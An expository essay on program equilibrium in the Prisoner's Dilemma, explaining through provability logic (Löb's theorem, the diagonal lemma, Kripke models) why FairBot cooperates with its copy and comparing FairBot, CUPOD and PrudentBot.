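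Even so, Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no program that learns about its opponents only by running them can secure full cooperation among the pirates. The proof assumes that no program is designed to run forever in response to an unfavorable result. Every such program has a simulation depth, and the others can detect a deviation only from a greater depth. A pirate who defects only at sufficiently great depths therefore escapes detection too often for punishment to deter it. Exactly which equilibria these programs can reach is an open question.

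## The rule with provability, and the proof that F(F) cooperates

The plain equation leaves F(F) open, and no always-halting program satisfies it against every opponent. Both problems disappear if FairBot responds to a proof about its opponent's move instead of the move itself. It then cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot:

F(X) ↔ □X(F).

This is the provability equation. As a program, in the form that Barasz and colleagues use, it looks like this:

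```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

FairBot could search for the proof by going through all finite lists of sentences, shortest first, and checking whether each one is a PA proof ending in "X cooperates with FairBot". If there is such a proof, FairBot eventually finds it and cooperates. If there is none, the search never ends and FairBot never makes a move. A programmer can solve this by limiting the length of the proofs. If FairBot is a formula of arithmetic instead, F(X) is true when PA proves that X cooperates and false otherwise. F then has a definite move against every opponent, although no computer can always work out which.

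### A definition that mentions itself

FairBot's definition refers to FairBot, and a definition that refers to the thing it defines may define nothing. For example, no number satisfies "let n be the number that equals n + 1". We therefore have to show that some formula F satisfies the provability equation.

The diagonal lemma does this. It is the arithmetical version of quining, and Gödel used the same idea to build his unprovable sentence. For FairBot, the construction has three steps:

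1. Take a formula with two blanks whose Gödel number is y. Let s(y) be the number of the formula we get by writing y into the second blank.
2. Let G be the following formula with blanks x and y: "PA proves the sentence we get by writing s(y) into the blank of formula number x."
3. Let g be the Gödel number of G, and let F be the formula we get by writing g into G's second blank.

None of these steps uses F before F is defined. But s(g) is the number of the formula we get by writing g into G's second blank, and that formula is F. So F(X) is the sentence "PA proves the sentence we get by writing F's number into X's blank", which is □X(F). PA can carry out this substitution, so the provability equation is a theorem of PA for every opponent X. The proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy depends on the equation being a theorem of PA.

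The same construction doesn't work for the plain equation. In step 2, "PA proves the sentence" would have to become "the sentence is true", and Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic can express truth for all arithmetical sentences.

No formula satisfies the plain equation against every opponent. For any F, the diagonal lemma gives an opponent V that ignores its input and does the opposite of what F does against V, so V(F) and F(V) differ. This is the earlier argument about always-halting programs, applied to formulas.

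### Why FairBot is unexploitable

FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves only truths, then X does cooperate, so FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

The argument assumes that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Levine states a narrower assumption, that PA proves only true statements about the outputs of the programs in question. If the opponent halts and returns D, consistency is enough, because PA can verify the finished run and so proves that the opponent defects. If PA also proved that the opponent cooperates, it would be inconsistent.

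A consistent proof system doesn't protect FairBot against every formula. Suppose a version of FairBot uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this system is consistent if PA is. Let the opponent cooperate if and only if PA proves 0=1. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this FairBot can use the false axiom to prove that PA proves 0=1, and therefore that the opponent cooperates. It then cooperates, but PA doesn't prove 0=1, so the opponent defects and FairBot gets 0.

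PA cannot prove in general that the ordinary FairBot is unexploitable. The claim "if FairBot cooperates with X, then X cooperates with FairBot" amounts to □X(F) → X(F). By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves X(F). It therefore can't prove the claim for DefectBot, although the claim is true. Anyone who submits FairBot has to trust PA without a proof in PA that this trust is justified.

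### Cooperators that FairBot exploits

The plain equation requires that if either player cooperates, so does the other. Under the provability equation, X still cooperates with FairBot whenever FairBot cooperates with X, but X may cooperate without FairBot doing the same, because PA may be unable to prove that X cooperates.

For example, suppose an opponent cooperates unless PA proves 0=1. PA is consistent, so the opponent cooperates. But PA cannot prove that it cooperates, because that would amount to proving PA's own consistency. FairBot therefore defects and gets 3, while the opponent gets 0. A FairBot that used PA+1 would cooperate with this opponent, because the consistency of PA is an axiom of PA+1. It would still defect against an opponent that cooperates unless PA+1 proves 0=1.

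The opponent V does the opposite of F. If FairBot cooperated with V, PA would have proved that V cooperates. But V defects whenever FairBot cooperates, so PA would have proved a falsehood. FairBot therefore defects, and V cooperates. This match led to a contradiction under the plain equation, but it now has a definite, though unequal, result.

### F(F) and Henkin's question

When FairBot plays its own copy, X is F, and the provability equation becomes

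F(F) ↔ □F(F).

Let p be the sentence F(F), which is true if the copies cooperate. The plain equation gave p ↔ p, which every sentence satisfies. With the box, the equation gives p ↔ □p, so p is equivalent to the statement that p is provable. Henkin asked about sentences of this kind in 1952.

Henkin asked whether his sentence was "provable or independent", where "independent" means that the system can neither prove nor refute it. He left out the possibility that the system refutes it. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), think he had probably seen why this can't happen. If PA proved that p is false, it would also prove that □p is false, and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

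PA therefore cannot prove that two FairBots defect against each other. It either proves that they cooperate or proves nothing about the match, in which case neither copy finds a proof and both defect.

Löb's theorem rules out the second case. PA proves □p → p, because this is one half of p ↔ □p. By the theorem, PA proves p. So there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy, and FairBot finds it and cooperates.

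*On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) warns that one cannot infer the truth of such a sentence from its provability alone, since a system with false axioms can prove false sentences, including sentences about its own proofs. Showing that FairBot cooperates with its copy does not require soundness, because FairBot's code makes it cooperate if a proof exists that its copy cooperates, and such a proof does exist. Soundness is needed to show that FairBot is unexploitable.

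### Löb's theorem, line by line

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three rules about provability, which hold for all sentences s and t.

- **Rule 1.** If PA proves s, then PA proves □s. A proof is a finite list, and PA can verify it.
- **Rule 2.** PA proves □(s → t) → (□s → □t). If we write a proof of s → t and a proof of s one after the other, one further line gives t.
- **Rule 3.** PA proves □s → □□s. This is rule 1 again, as a theorem of PA.

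Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, listed five conditions, but Halbach and Visser show that these three are enough.

The proof also needs a sentence L that is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then p", where p means that FairBot cooperates with its copy. The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists. Every line in the table is a theorem of PA.

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
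|---|---|---|
| 1 | □p → p | FairBot's code |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → p) | diagonal lemma |
| 3 | L → (□L → p) | half of line 2 |
| 4 | □(L → (□L → p)) | rule 1 on line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □(□L → p) | rule 2 on line 4 |
| 6 | □(□L → p) → (□□L → □p) | rule 2 |
| 7 | □L → □□L | rule 3 |
| 8 | □L → □p | lines 5, 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □L → p | lines 8 and 1 |
| 10 | L | lines 9 and 2 |
| 11 | □L | rule 1 on line 10 |
| 12 | p | lines 9 and 11 |

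Lines 3 to 8 show that if L has a proof, so does p. Suppose we have a proof of L. By the definition of L, we can turn it into a proof of "if PA proves L, then p". We can also verify the proof of L, which gives a proof that PA proves L. Together these yield a proof of p.

Line 9 then uses FairBot's code. If p has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p is true. Hence if L has a proof, p is true. This is the statement L, so PA has proved L. Since L has a proof, p follows.

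The argument does not assume that L or p is true. It requires only that PA can prove what FairBot would do given a proof, which PA can do without running FairBot. There is therefore no regress like the copying program's, even though each FairBot seems to have to wait for a proof about the other.

Löb pointed out that a similar argument in ordinary language leads to a paradox. For any sentence A, let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A is true. This is what B claims, so B is true, and therefore A is true. We could prove any sentence this way, including "the moon is made of cheese".

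PA avoids the paradox because it has "provable" in place of "true". In ordinary language, the counterpart of line 1, "if A is true, then A", holds for every A. PA proves "if A is provable, then A" only when it can prove A. If we put 0=1 in place of p, lines 2 to 8 still hold, but PA can't prove line 1, so the proof fails. For FairBot, line 1 holds because the programmer made the program cooperate when it finds the proof.

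Löb's first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and a referee suggested the general theorem. Halbach and Visser report that Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

### Two FairBots with different code

In the match above, both players have the same text, so F(F) stands for both moves. Barasz and colleagues call this a tidy logical accident and give a proof that doesn't rely on it. Suppose two programmers independently write FairBots F₁ and F₂ in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "F₁ cooperates with F₂", and let B be "F₂ cooperates with F₁".

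If PA proves A, then F₂ finds the proof and cooperates. If PA proves B, then F₁ does the same. PA can verify both facts from the code, so it proves

□A → B and □B → A.

Neither implication has the form that Löb's theorem requires, because the sentence in the box differs from the one outside it. To get the right form, we apply the theorem to the combined sentence "A and B":

1. Suppose PA proves "A and B". Then it proves A, and it proves B.
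2. Since it proves A, B is true. Since it proves B, A is true.
3. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both programs find their proofs and cooperate, even if they differ in comments, variable names, programming language or how they encode text as numbers. CliqueBot defects in all these cases.

Each program must follow the rule, and PA must be able to prove that it does. Suppose we change FairBot so that it cooperates exactly when PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. Since PA is consistent, the changed program satisfies the provability equation against every opponent. But it defects against its own copy. If PA proved that the changed program cooperates with any opponent, it would also prove that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so neither copy finds a proof that the other cooperates.

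The changed program and an ordinary FairBot also defect against each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the changed program cooperates, and there is no such proof. PA can't prove that FairBot cooperates either, because FairBot doesn't. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs like this one, called WaitFairBot, to show that a modal agent can fail to cooperate with opponents that are slow enough to commit.

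### FairBots with different proof systems

The two programs don't have to use the same axioms. Suppose F₁ searches for proofs in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, while F₂ searches in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two FairBots still cooperate, even though these systems contradict each other.

They cooperate because both systems contain PA. Any proof in PA is also a proof in both systems, and PA can verify this from their lists of axioms. Let □ still refer to proofs in PA. If PA proves A, then F₂'s system also proves A, so F₂ cooperates. If PA proves B, F₁ cooperates for the same reason. So PA proves □A → B and □B → A, as before, and therefore proves "A and B". Each program finds this proof in its own system without using the disputed axiom.

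More generally, Barasz and colleagues require a common system S that meets three conditions:

- Löb's theorem holds for S.
- Both programs' systems prove everything that S proves.
- S can prove that the second condition holds.

F₂ uses the unsound system from the earlier example, in which an opponent exploited FairBot. It cooperates with other FairBots as reliably as a sound version does, but it also cooperates with some defectors. So a program's record of cooperating with other FairBots doesn't show that its axioms are safe.

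### A modalized equation has exactly one solution

The equation p ↔ □p belongs to a large class of equations that logicians study in Gödel-Löb logic, or GL. GL leaves out numbers and keeps only letters for sentences, the usual connectives such as "and" and "not", and the box. Its rules for the box are the three above together with Löb's theorem, in the form

□(□s → s) → □s.

Every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA when we replace the letters with arithmetical sentences and read the box as "PA proves".

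A formula is modalized in p if p appears only inside boxes. So □p and "not □p" are modalized in p, but p itself and "p or □p" are not. Two theorems hold for any equation p ↔ φ(p) whose right side is modalized in p:

- **Existence.** GL contains a formula that solves the equation and doesn't mention p.
- **Uniqueness.** Any two solutions are provably equivalent.

The diagonal lemma gives a self-referential solution in arithmetic. The existence theorem shows that we can also write the solution without self-reference. For Henkin's equation, p ↔ □p, the solution is any sentence that PA proves, such as 0=0. For Gödel's equation, p ↔ not □p, it is "PA is consistent".

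The uniqueness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose p and q both solve Henkin's equation, so PA proves p ↔ □p and q ↔ □q. We want to show that PA proves p ↔ q.

1. Suppose PA proves p ↔ q. Then it can turn a proof of either sentence into a proof of the other, so □p ↔ □q.
2. But p is equivalent to □p, and q to □q. So p ↔ q.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □(p ↔ q) → (p ↔ q).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p ↔ q.

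The same proof works for any modalized equation, because sentences that PA proves equivalent are interchangeable inside a box. It fails if p appears outside a box, because we can't infer anything about the unboxed p and q from the fact that PA proves p ↔ q unless we also assume that PA's theorems are true.

Halbach and Visser credit the uniqueness theorem to Dick de Jongh, Giovanni Sambin and Claudio Bernardi, who proved it independently in the 1970s. De Jongh was also the first to prove the existence theorem, in 1974, though he didn't publish his proof. Logicians have since found several other proofs, including one in 2009.

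The box fixes both failures of the plain equation. In the table, p is the sentence "F cooperates with the opponent named in the first column."

| Opponent | Plain equation | Its solutions | Provability equation | Its only solution | F's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy of F | p ↔ p | every sentence | p ↔ □p | 0=0 | C |
| V, which does the opposite of F | p ↔ not p | none | p ↔ □(not p) | "PA is inconsistent" | D |

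To check the second row, suppose p is "PA is inconsistent". Then "not p" is "PA is consistent", and □(not p) means that PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA does this only if it is inconsistent, so the two sides are equivalent. Since PA is in fact consistent, p is false and F defects.

Uniqueness applies to the result of a match, not to the program's text. F₁ and F₂ both satisfy the provability equation but have different texts, so an opponent that cooperates only with the exact text of F₁ will defect against F₂.

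### Why the copies don't both defect

Mutual defection can seem just as reasonable. Each FairBot searches for a proof that the other cooperates, neither finds one, and both defect. Then p is false and PA does not prove p, so both sides of p ↔ □p are false and the equation holds. Barasz and colleagues say that either outcome seems philosophically consistent.

Lines 1 to 12 above construct a proof that the copies cooperate, so it is a mistake to assume that neither FairBot finds one. The intuition uses only the truth of p ↔ □p, which is compatible with defection. But PA also proves this equation and derives from it that the copies cooperate, so both copies are certain to find a proof.

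The cautious version of FairBot shows why it matters that PA can prove the equation. It satisfies the same equation, but PA cannot prove that it does. Its copies therefore search for a proof, find none and defect, as the intuition predicts.

The uniqueness theorem applies only when PA proves the equation, so it isn't enough for the equation to be true. Henkin's equation is true for both 0=0 and 0=1, just as the plain equation is true for both C and D. But PA can't prove the equation for 0=1, for the same reason as with 2+2=5, so 0=1 doesn't count as a solution.

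FairBot's rule also treats the two moves differently. If PA proves that the copies cooperate, they cooperate, but a proof that they defect would not make them defect, because FairBot doesn't look for one. Barasz and colleagues attribute the copies' cooperation to this positive criterion for action. A program that instead cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects will defect against its own copy, by the same argument with the two moves exchanged.

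### Kreisel's objection

Line 1 depends on FairBot's code, but lines 4 to 8 depend on how we write "PA proves" in arithmetic. The logician Georg Kreisel raised this issue in 1953, two years before Löb's paper, when he replied to Henkin that the answer to his question depends on which formula expresses provability.

Kreisel accepted any formula P(x) such that PA proves P(n) exactly when it proves the sentence with number n. He found one such formula for which Henkin's sentence is provable and another for which PA refutes it. Henkin suggested simpler examples, which Halbach (2021) sets out in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*. The refutable example uses the formula "x is not k, and PA proves x", where k is the sentence "k is not k, and PA proves k", which we get by applying the formula to k. PA refutes this sentence because it proves that k is k.

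The formula still meets Kreisel's condition. It differs from ordinary provability only in excluding k, which PA doesn't prove if PA is consistent. For the provable example, we replace "x is not k, and PA proves x" with "x is k, or PA proves x". The new k is "k is k, or PA proves k", which PA proves immediately.

We can build the refutable example into FairBot. Suppose a programmer edits FairBot's proof search to ignore any proof that the program cooperates with its own copy. The edited program defects against its copy, and PA can prove this from the code. PA therefore has no proof that the copies cooperate, so the edit never causes the search to ignore an actual proof. The edited program still cooperates with every opponent that PA proves will cooperate with it, including the ordinary FairBot, even though its copies defect against each other.

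Henkin rejected Kreisel's examples in a 1954 review. He argued that a formula such as "x is provable or is equal to k" picks out the same sentences as "x is provable" but expresses a different proposition. He wanted an answer for the standard formula, "there is a number that encodes a proof of x", and Löb's theorem supplied it.

Löb's approach also shows that the refutable example fails because it breaks rule 2. PA proves "if 0=1, then k", because anything follows from a false statement. If rule 2 held for the search with the exception, PA could prove that a proof of 0=1 would lead the search to accept k. But PA can prove from the code that the search never accepts k. PA could then prove that it has no proof of 0=1, and so prove its own consistency.

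Halbach adds that Kreisel's result also depends on how one constructs the self-referential sentence. If we apply the standard diagonal construction to the same formula, "x is not k, and PA proves x", we get a different sentence, and PA proves it. Other formulas that meet Kreisel's condition give other results even with the standard construction. Albert Visser found one whose Henkin sentence PA refutes, and Lavinia Picollo found one whose Henkin sentence PA can neither prove nor refute. Visser also showed that a notion of provability due to Solomon Feferman, which does not satisfy Löb's conditions either, has infinitely many Henkin sentences, no two of them equivalent.

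But if the formula obeys the three rules, all its Henkin sentences are provable, however one constructs them. So a programmer who wants FairBots to cooperate needs a proof search for which PA can establish these rules. A search that merely finds the right theorems may not be enough.

Satisfying the three rules doesn't make a program safe, however. Halbach and Visser point out that the formula x = x, which is true of every sentence, also satisfies them. Löb's answer to Henkin still holds, because it only requires that every reasonable formula for provability satisfy the rules. But a FairBot that used x = x as its test would accept every sentence as proved. It would cooperate with its copy, as Löb's theorem requires, but also with DefectBot.

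## Computing FairBot's result against other programs

The twelve-line proof that two FairBots cooperate settled only one match. If both players' rules are formulas of GL, we can find the result of any match without looking for a proof. We fill in a row of truth values until the values stop changing, and the last value is the program's move.

### Worlds numbered from 0

We assign the truth values at the points of a Kripke model, a structure for evaluating formulas with boxes. These points are called worlds, and we number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each world sees every lower-numbered world, so world 3 sees worlds 0, 1 and 2, and world 0 sees none.

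A formula can be true (T) at some worlds and false (F) at others. Words such as "and" and "not" work as usual within each world. □p is true at a world if p is true at every world below it.

Every boxed formula is therefore true at world 0, even □(0=1), because world 0 sees no world where the formula inside the box could be false. In the same way, a teacher with no pupils can truthfully say that all her pupils passed.

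In terms of arithmetic, world 0 is a hypothetical situation in which PA is inconsistent and therefore proves every sentence. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on.

None of these situations is real if PA proves only truths, because all the systems in the series are then consistent. PA itself rules out none of the worlds, PA+1 rules out world 0, and PA+2 rules out worlds 0 and 1. This gives two rules for reading a row:

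- The value that the row finally keeps is the actual one. T means that the program cooperates, and F means that it defects.
- If the row keeps this value from world 0 on, PA proves the result. If it does so only from world 1 on, the proof needs PA+1, and if only from world 2 on, it needs PA+2.

For FairBot against its copy, the equation is p ↔ □p. At world 0, □p is true, so p is true. Only world 0 is accessible from world 1, and p is true there, so □p and p are true at world 1. The same step works for every later world, so the row is T T T ... .

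CooperateBot cooperates at every world, so "PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates" is true at every world, and FairBot's row is again all T. DefectBot cooperates at no world. FairBot cooperates with it at world 0, because the box is true there whatever it contains. Every later world sees world 0, where DefectBot defects, so the box is false and FairBot defects from world 1 on.

| FairBot's opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | FairBot's move | Weakest system that proves it |
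|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | T | T | T | T | C | PA |
| CooperateBot | T | T | T | T | C | PA |
| DefectBot | T | F | F | F | D | PA+1 |

PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot because of the T in the last row. PA can't rule out world 0, but PA+1 can.

FairBot's formula is modalized, which means its value at a world depends only on lower worlds. We have already filled those in, so there is only one way to complete the row.

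### When to stop

A row can change more than once, as it does for the cautious FairBot from the previous section, which cooperates exactly when PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. Let c be "the cautious program cooperates with FairBot" and f be "FairBot cooperates with the cautious program". Then c is equivalent to "PA is consistent and □f", and f is equivalent to □c.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
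|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA is consistent | F | T | T | T |
| □f | T | T | F | F |
| c | F | T | F | F |
| f, which is □c | T | F | F | F |

Anyone who stopped at world 1 would conclude that the cautious program cooperates, but both programs defect.

We can stop once every boxed formula keeps its value from one world to the next. The values at one world determine those at the next, so nothing changes after that. Each boxed formula can change only once, from T to F, because a higher world sees everything that a lower one sees. So if the formulas in a match contain five boxes, the rows settle by world 5 at the latest.

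The software that Barasz and Herreshoff wrote at the 2013 workshop automates this kind of calculation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes it as efficient enough to run tournaments between dozens of programs. The method covers modal agents, whose moves depend only on what PA can prove about their opponents' behaviour, but not CliqueBot, which reacts to the opponent's text.

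### "Cooperate unless defection is proved"

FairBot defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. A more trusting program would cooperate unless it finds a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues call this program CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Its equation is

CUPOD(X) ↔ not □(not X(CUPOD)).

When the program plays a copy of itself, the equation becomes q ↔ not □(not q). At world 0 the box is true, so q is false. World 1 sees only world 0, where "not q" is true, so the box is true and q is again false. The row is F F F ..., so PA proves that the copies defect.

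Most people expect the reverse because CUPOD seems kinder. It defects only when it has a proof that its opponent defects too, so it never exploits anyone. Critch and colleagues draw a practical warning from this for institutions that get along mainly because they know little about each other. If each is ready to defect once it can predict that the other will, sharing more information may make the prediction come true.

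Now let CUPOD play FairBot. Let a be "CUPOD cooperates with FairBot" and b be "FairBot cooperates with CUPOD".

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ↔ not □(not b) | F | T | T | T |
| b ↔ □a | T | F | F | F |

CUPOD cooperates and FairBot defects, so FairBot gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. The plain equation requires FairBot to do what CUPOD does, so FairBot violates it here.

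FairBot defects against CUPOD, even though CUPOD cooperates. CUPOD cooperates only because PA has no proof that FairBot defects. To prove that CUPOD cooperates, PA would have to prove that no such proof exists, and so prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. FairBot therefore finds no proof that CUPOD cooperates.

The rows settle at world 1, so PA+1 does prove that CUPOD cooperates. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 therefore cooperates with CUPOD, and its row is T T T ... .

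### The same matches with a limit on proof length

A program that has to return an answer can search only a limited number of proofs. Let FairBot_k and CUPOD_k be the versions that consider proofs of at most k characters. Critch and colleagues proved that for large k, two copies of CUPOD_k defect against each other. They also conjectured, but couldn't prove, that FairBot_k defects against CUPOD_k while CUPOD_k cooperates.

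Symmetry doesn't prove that FairBot_k defects and CUPOD_k cooperates when they meet. CUPOD_k is FairBot_k with C and D exchanged, which suggests that the two make opposite moves. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. But exchanging the letters in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. A proof about C might just fit within k characters while the corresponding proof about D is slightly too long.

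Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, remove this obstacle by choosing a proof system that treats the two letters alike. They add two constants to PA, one for each move, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the constants turns any proof into another proof of the same length.

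FairBot_k searches for a proof that CUPOD_k cooperates with it. Exchanging C and D turns that statement into "FairBot_k defects against CUPOD_k", which CUPOD_k tries to prove. If the proof system treats C and D symmetrically, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot_k would cooperate and CUPOD_k would defect, so FairBot_k would have proved a false statement. Both searches therefore fail, and each program makes its default move: FairBot_k defects and CUPOD_k cooperates. This settles the match for every k, but only in proof systems with this symmetry. Critch and colleagues had left the proof system largely unspecified.

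Duclaux and colleagues also report settling several other problems from the 2022 paper and refuting one of its examples. The example concerns DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues presented its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise whose answer is mutual cooperation.

With unlimited proofs, we can check this answer by the method above. CooperateBot never defects, so "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is equivalent to "I don't cooperate". If d means that DIMCID cooperates, then d ↔ not □(not d). This is the same equation as CUPOD's against its own copy, so DIMCID defects against CooperateBot.

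Some matches between programs with limited proof lengths are still undecided. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CUPOD_k. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent's text is CUPOD_k's, and defects if it finds one. No such proof exists for FairBot_k, so CupodTrollBot cooperates with it. To cooperate in return, FairBot_k must find a proof of at most k characters that CupodTrollBot's search of proofs up to the same length fails.

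With no limit on proof length, FairBot would defect here for the same reason as against CUPOD. With a limit, PA can prove that the search fails, since it covers only finitely many texts, but a proof that checks them one by one is far too long for FairBot_k to find. If there were always a short enough proof, the system could prove in about k symbols that it contains no contradiction of about that length. Nobody knows whether it can. If it can't, FairBot_k defects, but if the required proof fits within the limit, both programs cooperate. FairBot_k's matches against DBot and EBot, two other programs in their collection, are undecided for the same reason.

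### Two FairBots are in equilibrium

Two FairBots cooperate and get 2 each. Suppose one player switches to another program. FairBot is unexploitable, so the new program can never get 3 against it. It gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. No switch raises the player's payoff above 2, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. *Program equilibrium* proofs of this kind show that the copies cooperate and that no other program does better against them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats these two parts separately.

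Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, so the existence of FairBot doesn't guarantee cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues tested which equilibria a population reaches. They simulated populations of eight programs, including FairBot_k, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and let programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation when they assumed that FairBot_k finds no proof in the two undecided matches. If it does find one, 95.9% of the populations reach full cooperation.

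A player who switches from FairBot to CooperateBot loses nothing, since CooperateBot also gets 2 against FairBot. In most of the simulated populations, FairBot_k ended up alongside CooperateBot and a tit-for-tat program. Such a population is easier to invade than one made up only of FairBots, because a defector gets 3 from every CooperateBot it meets.

### Should FairBot cooperate with CooperateBot?

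FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot but could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault. They anticipate the reply that it is a virtue to cooperate even with programs that trust blindly, and answer that people are too quick to anthropomorphize such programs.

Their example is a person with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect anyone. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate, put the patient in hospital and perhaps cause an outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, the patient is playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot. Cooperating would mean going out and infecting friends to repay the virus for its mildness, which nobody feels obliged to do.

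Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious, but it makes a serious point. Agents in the world aren't labeled, and things from viruses to governments behave as if they had goals. Almost any of them counts as a CooperateBot in some game. A program that cooperated with all of them would give up a great deal for nothing, because they would have acted the same way if it had defected.

One might object that we ignore the virus because we don't care about viruses, not because it cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues reply that if we cared about viruses as much as about our friends, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs already include everything the player cares about, so getting 3 is better for the player than getting 2. They also say that a virus able to predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly would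 be worth negotiating with, but such a virus would no longer be a CooperateBot.

This is a good argument for choosing another program, but it doesn't show that FairBot misapplies its own rule. CooperateBot cooperates and PA can prove it, so both the plain equation and the provability equation require FairBot to cooperate. A program that defects here follows a different rule, which makes an exception for opponents that would cooperate with anybody.

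FairBot's result against CUPOD is harder to call fair. Like CooperateBot, CUPOD cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot defects against it and scores 3 points. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot only because PA can prove that CooperateBot cooperates.

Exploiting CooperateBots might also help cooperation in the long run. Critch and colleagues suggest that a program that exploits CooperateBots could drive them out of a population. DefectBots would then be less likely to survive, since they would have fewer programs to exploit.

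### PrudentBot

PrudentBot makes the exception for unconditional cooperators. It cooperates with X if two conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test because it also cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot's first condition is the same as FairBot's, so it is unexploitable for the same reason.

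PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that the sentence follows from PA's consistency. We can therefore write PrudentBot's rule with ordinary boxes:

PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) and □(PA is consistent → not X(DefectBot)).

Suppose X is FairBot. The row for "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" is T F F ... . The implication in PrudentBot's second condition is true at world 0 because PA is inconsistent there, and true from world 1 on because FairBot defects against DefectBot. The second condition therefore holds at every world, so each program cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other does, as with two FairBots, and both rows are T T T ... .

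Against CooperateBot, the first condition always holds. The second becomes □(PA is consistent → CooperateBot defects against DefectBot). The implication is true only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent. Only world 0 is accessible from world 1, so the box is still true at world 1. World 1 is accessible from world 2 and every later world, so the box is false at all of them.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | First program's move | Weakest system that proves it |
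|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against PrudentBot | T | T | T | T | C | PA |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | T | T | T | T | C | PA |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | T | T | T | T | C | PA |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | T | F | F | F | D | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | T | T | F | F | D | PA+2 |

The table also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove that either does. If we used PA in both conditions, the modified PrudentBot would defect against both FairBot and a copy of itself.

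Using a system above PA+1 in the second condition lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs. One example is a slow FairBot, which cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Its row against DefectBot is T T F ..., so PA+1 can't prove that the slow FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PrudentBot therefore defects against the slow FairBot. A PrudentBot with PA+2 in the second condition cooperates with the slow FairBot and still defects against CooperateBot. As Barasz and colleagues point out, a stronger system doesn't make PrudentBot less safe, because PrudentBot still needs a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it.

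Programs with a limit on proof length have no similarly simple fix. Critch and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues explain that this is difficult because a bounded program can't switch to a stronger system to confirm that a search has failed; it can only allow longer proofs.

Each cell below gives the payoff to the player who submits the program in the first column.

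| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CUPOD | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CUPOD | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Against these five opponents, PrudentBot never does worse than FairBot and does better once, but it does worse against some other programs. One such program cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot and this program cooperate with each other and get 2 each, while PrudentBot and this program defect against each other and get 1 each. Barasz and colleagues prove that whenever two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. They don't expect to meet programs with such arbitrary criteria in practice,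 so they prefer PrudentBot, though they have no formal version of this argument.

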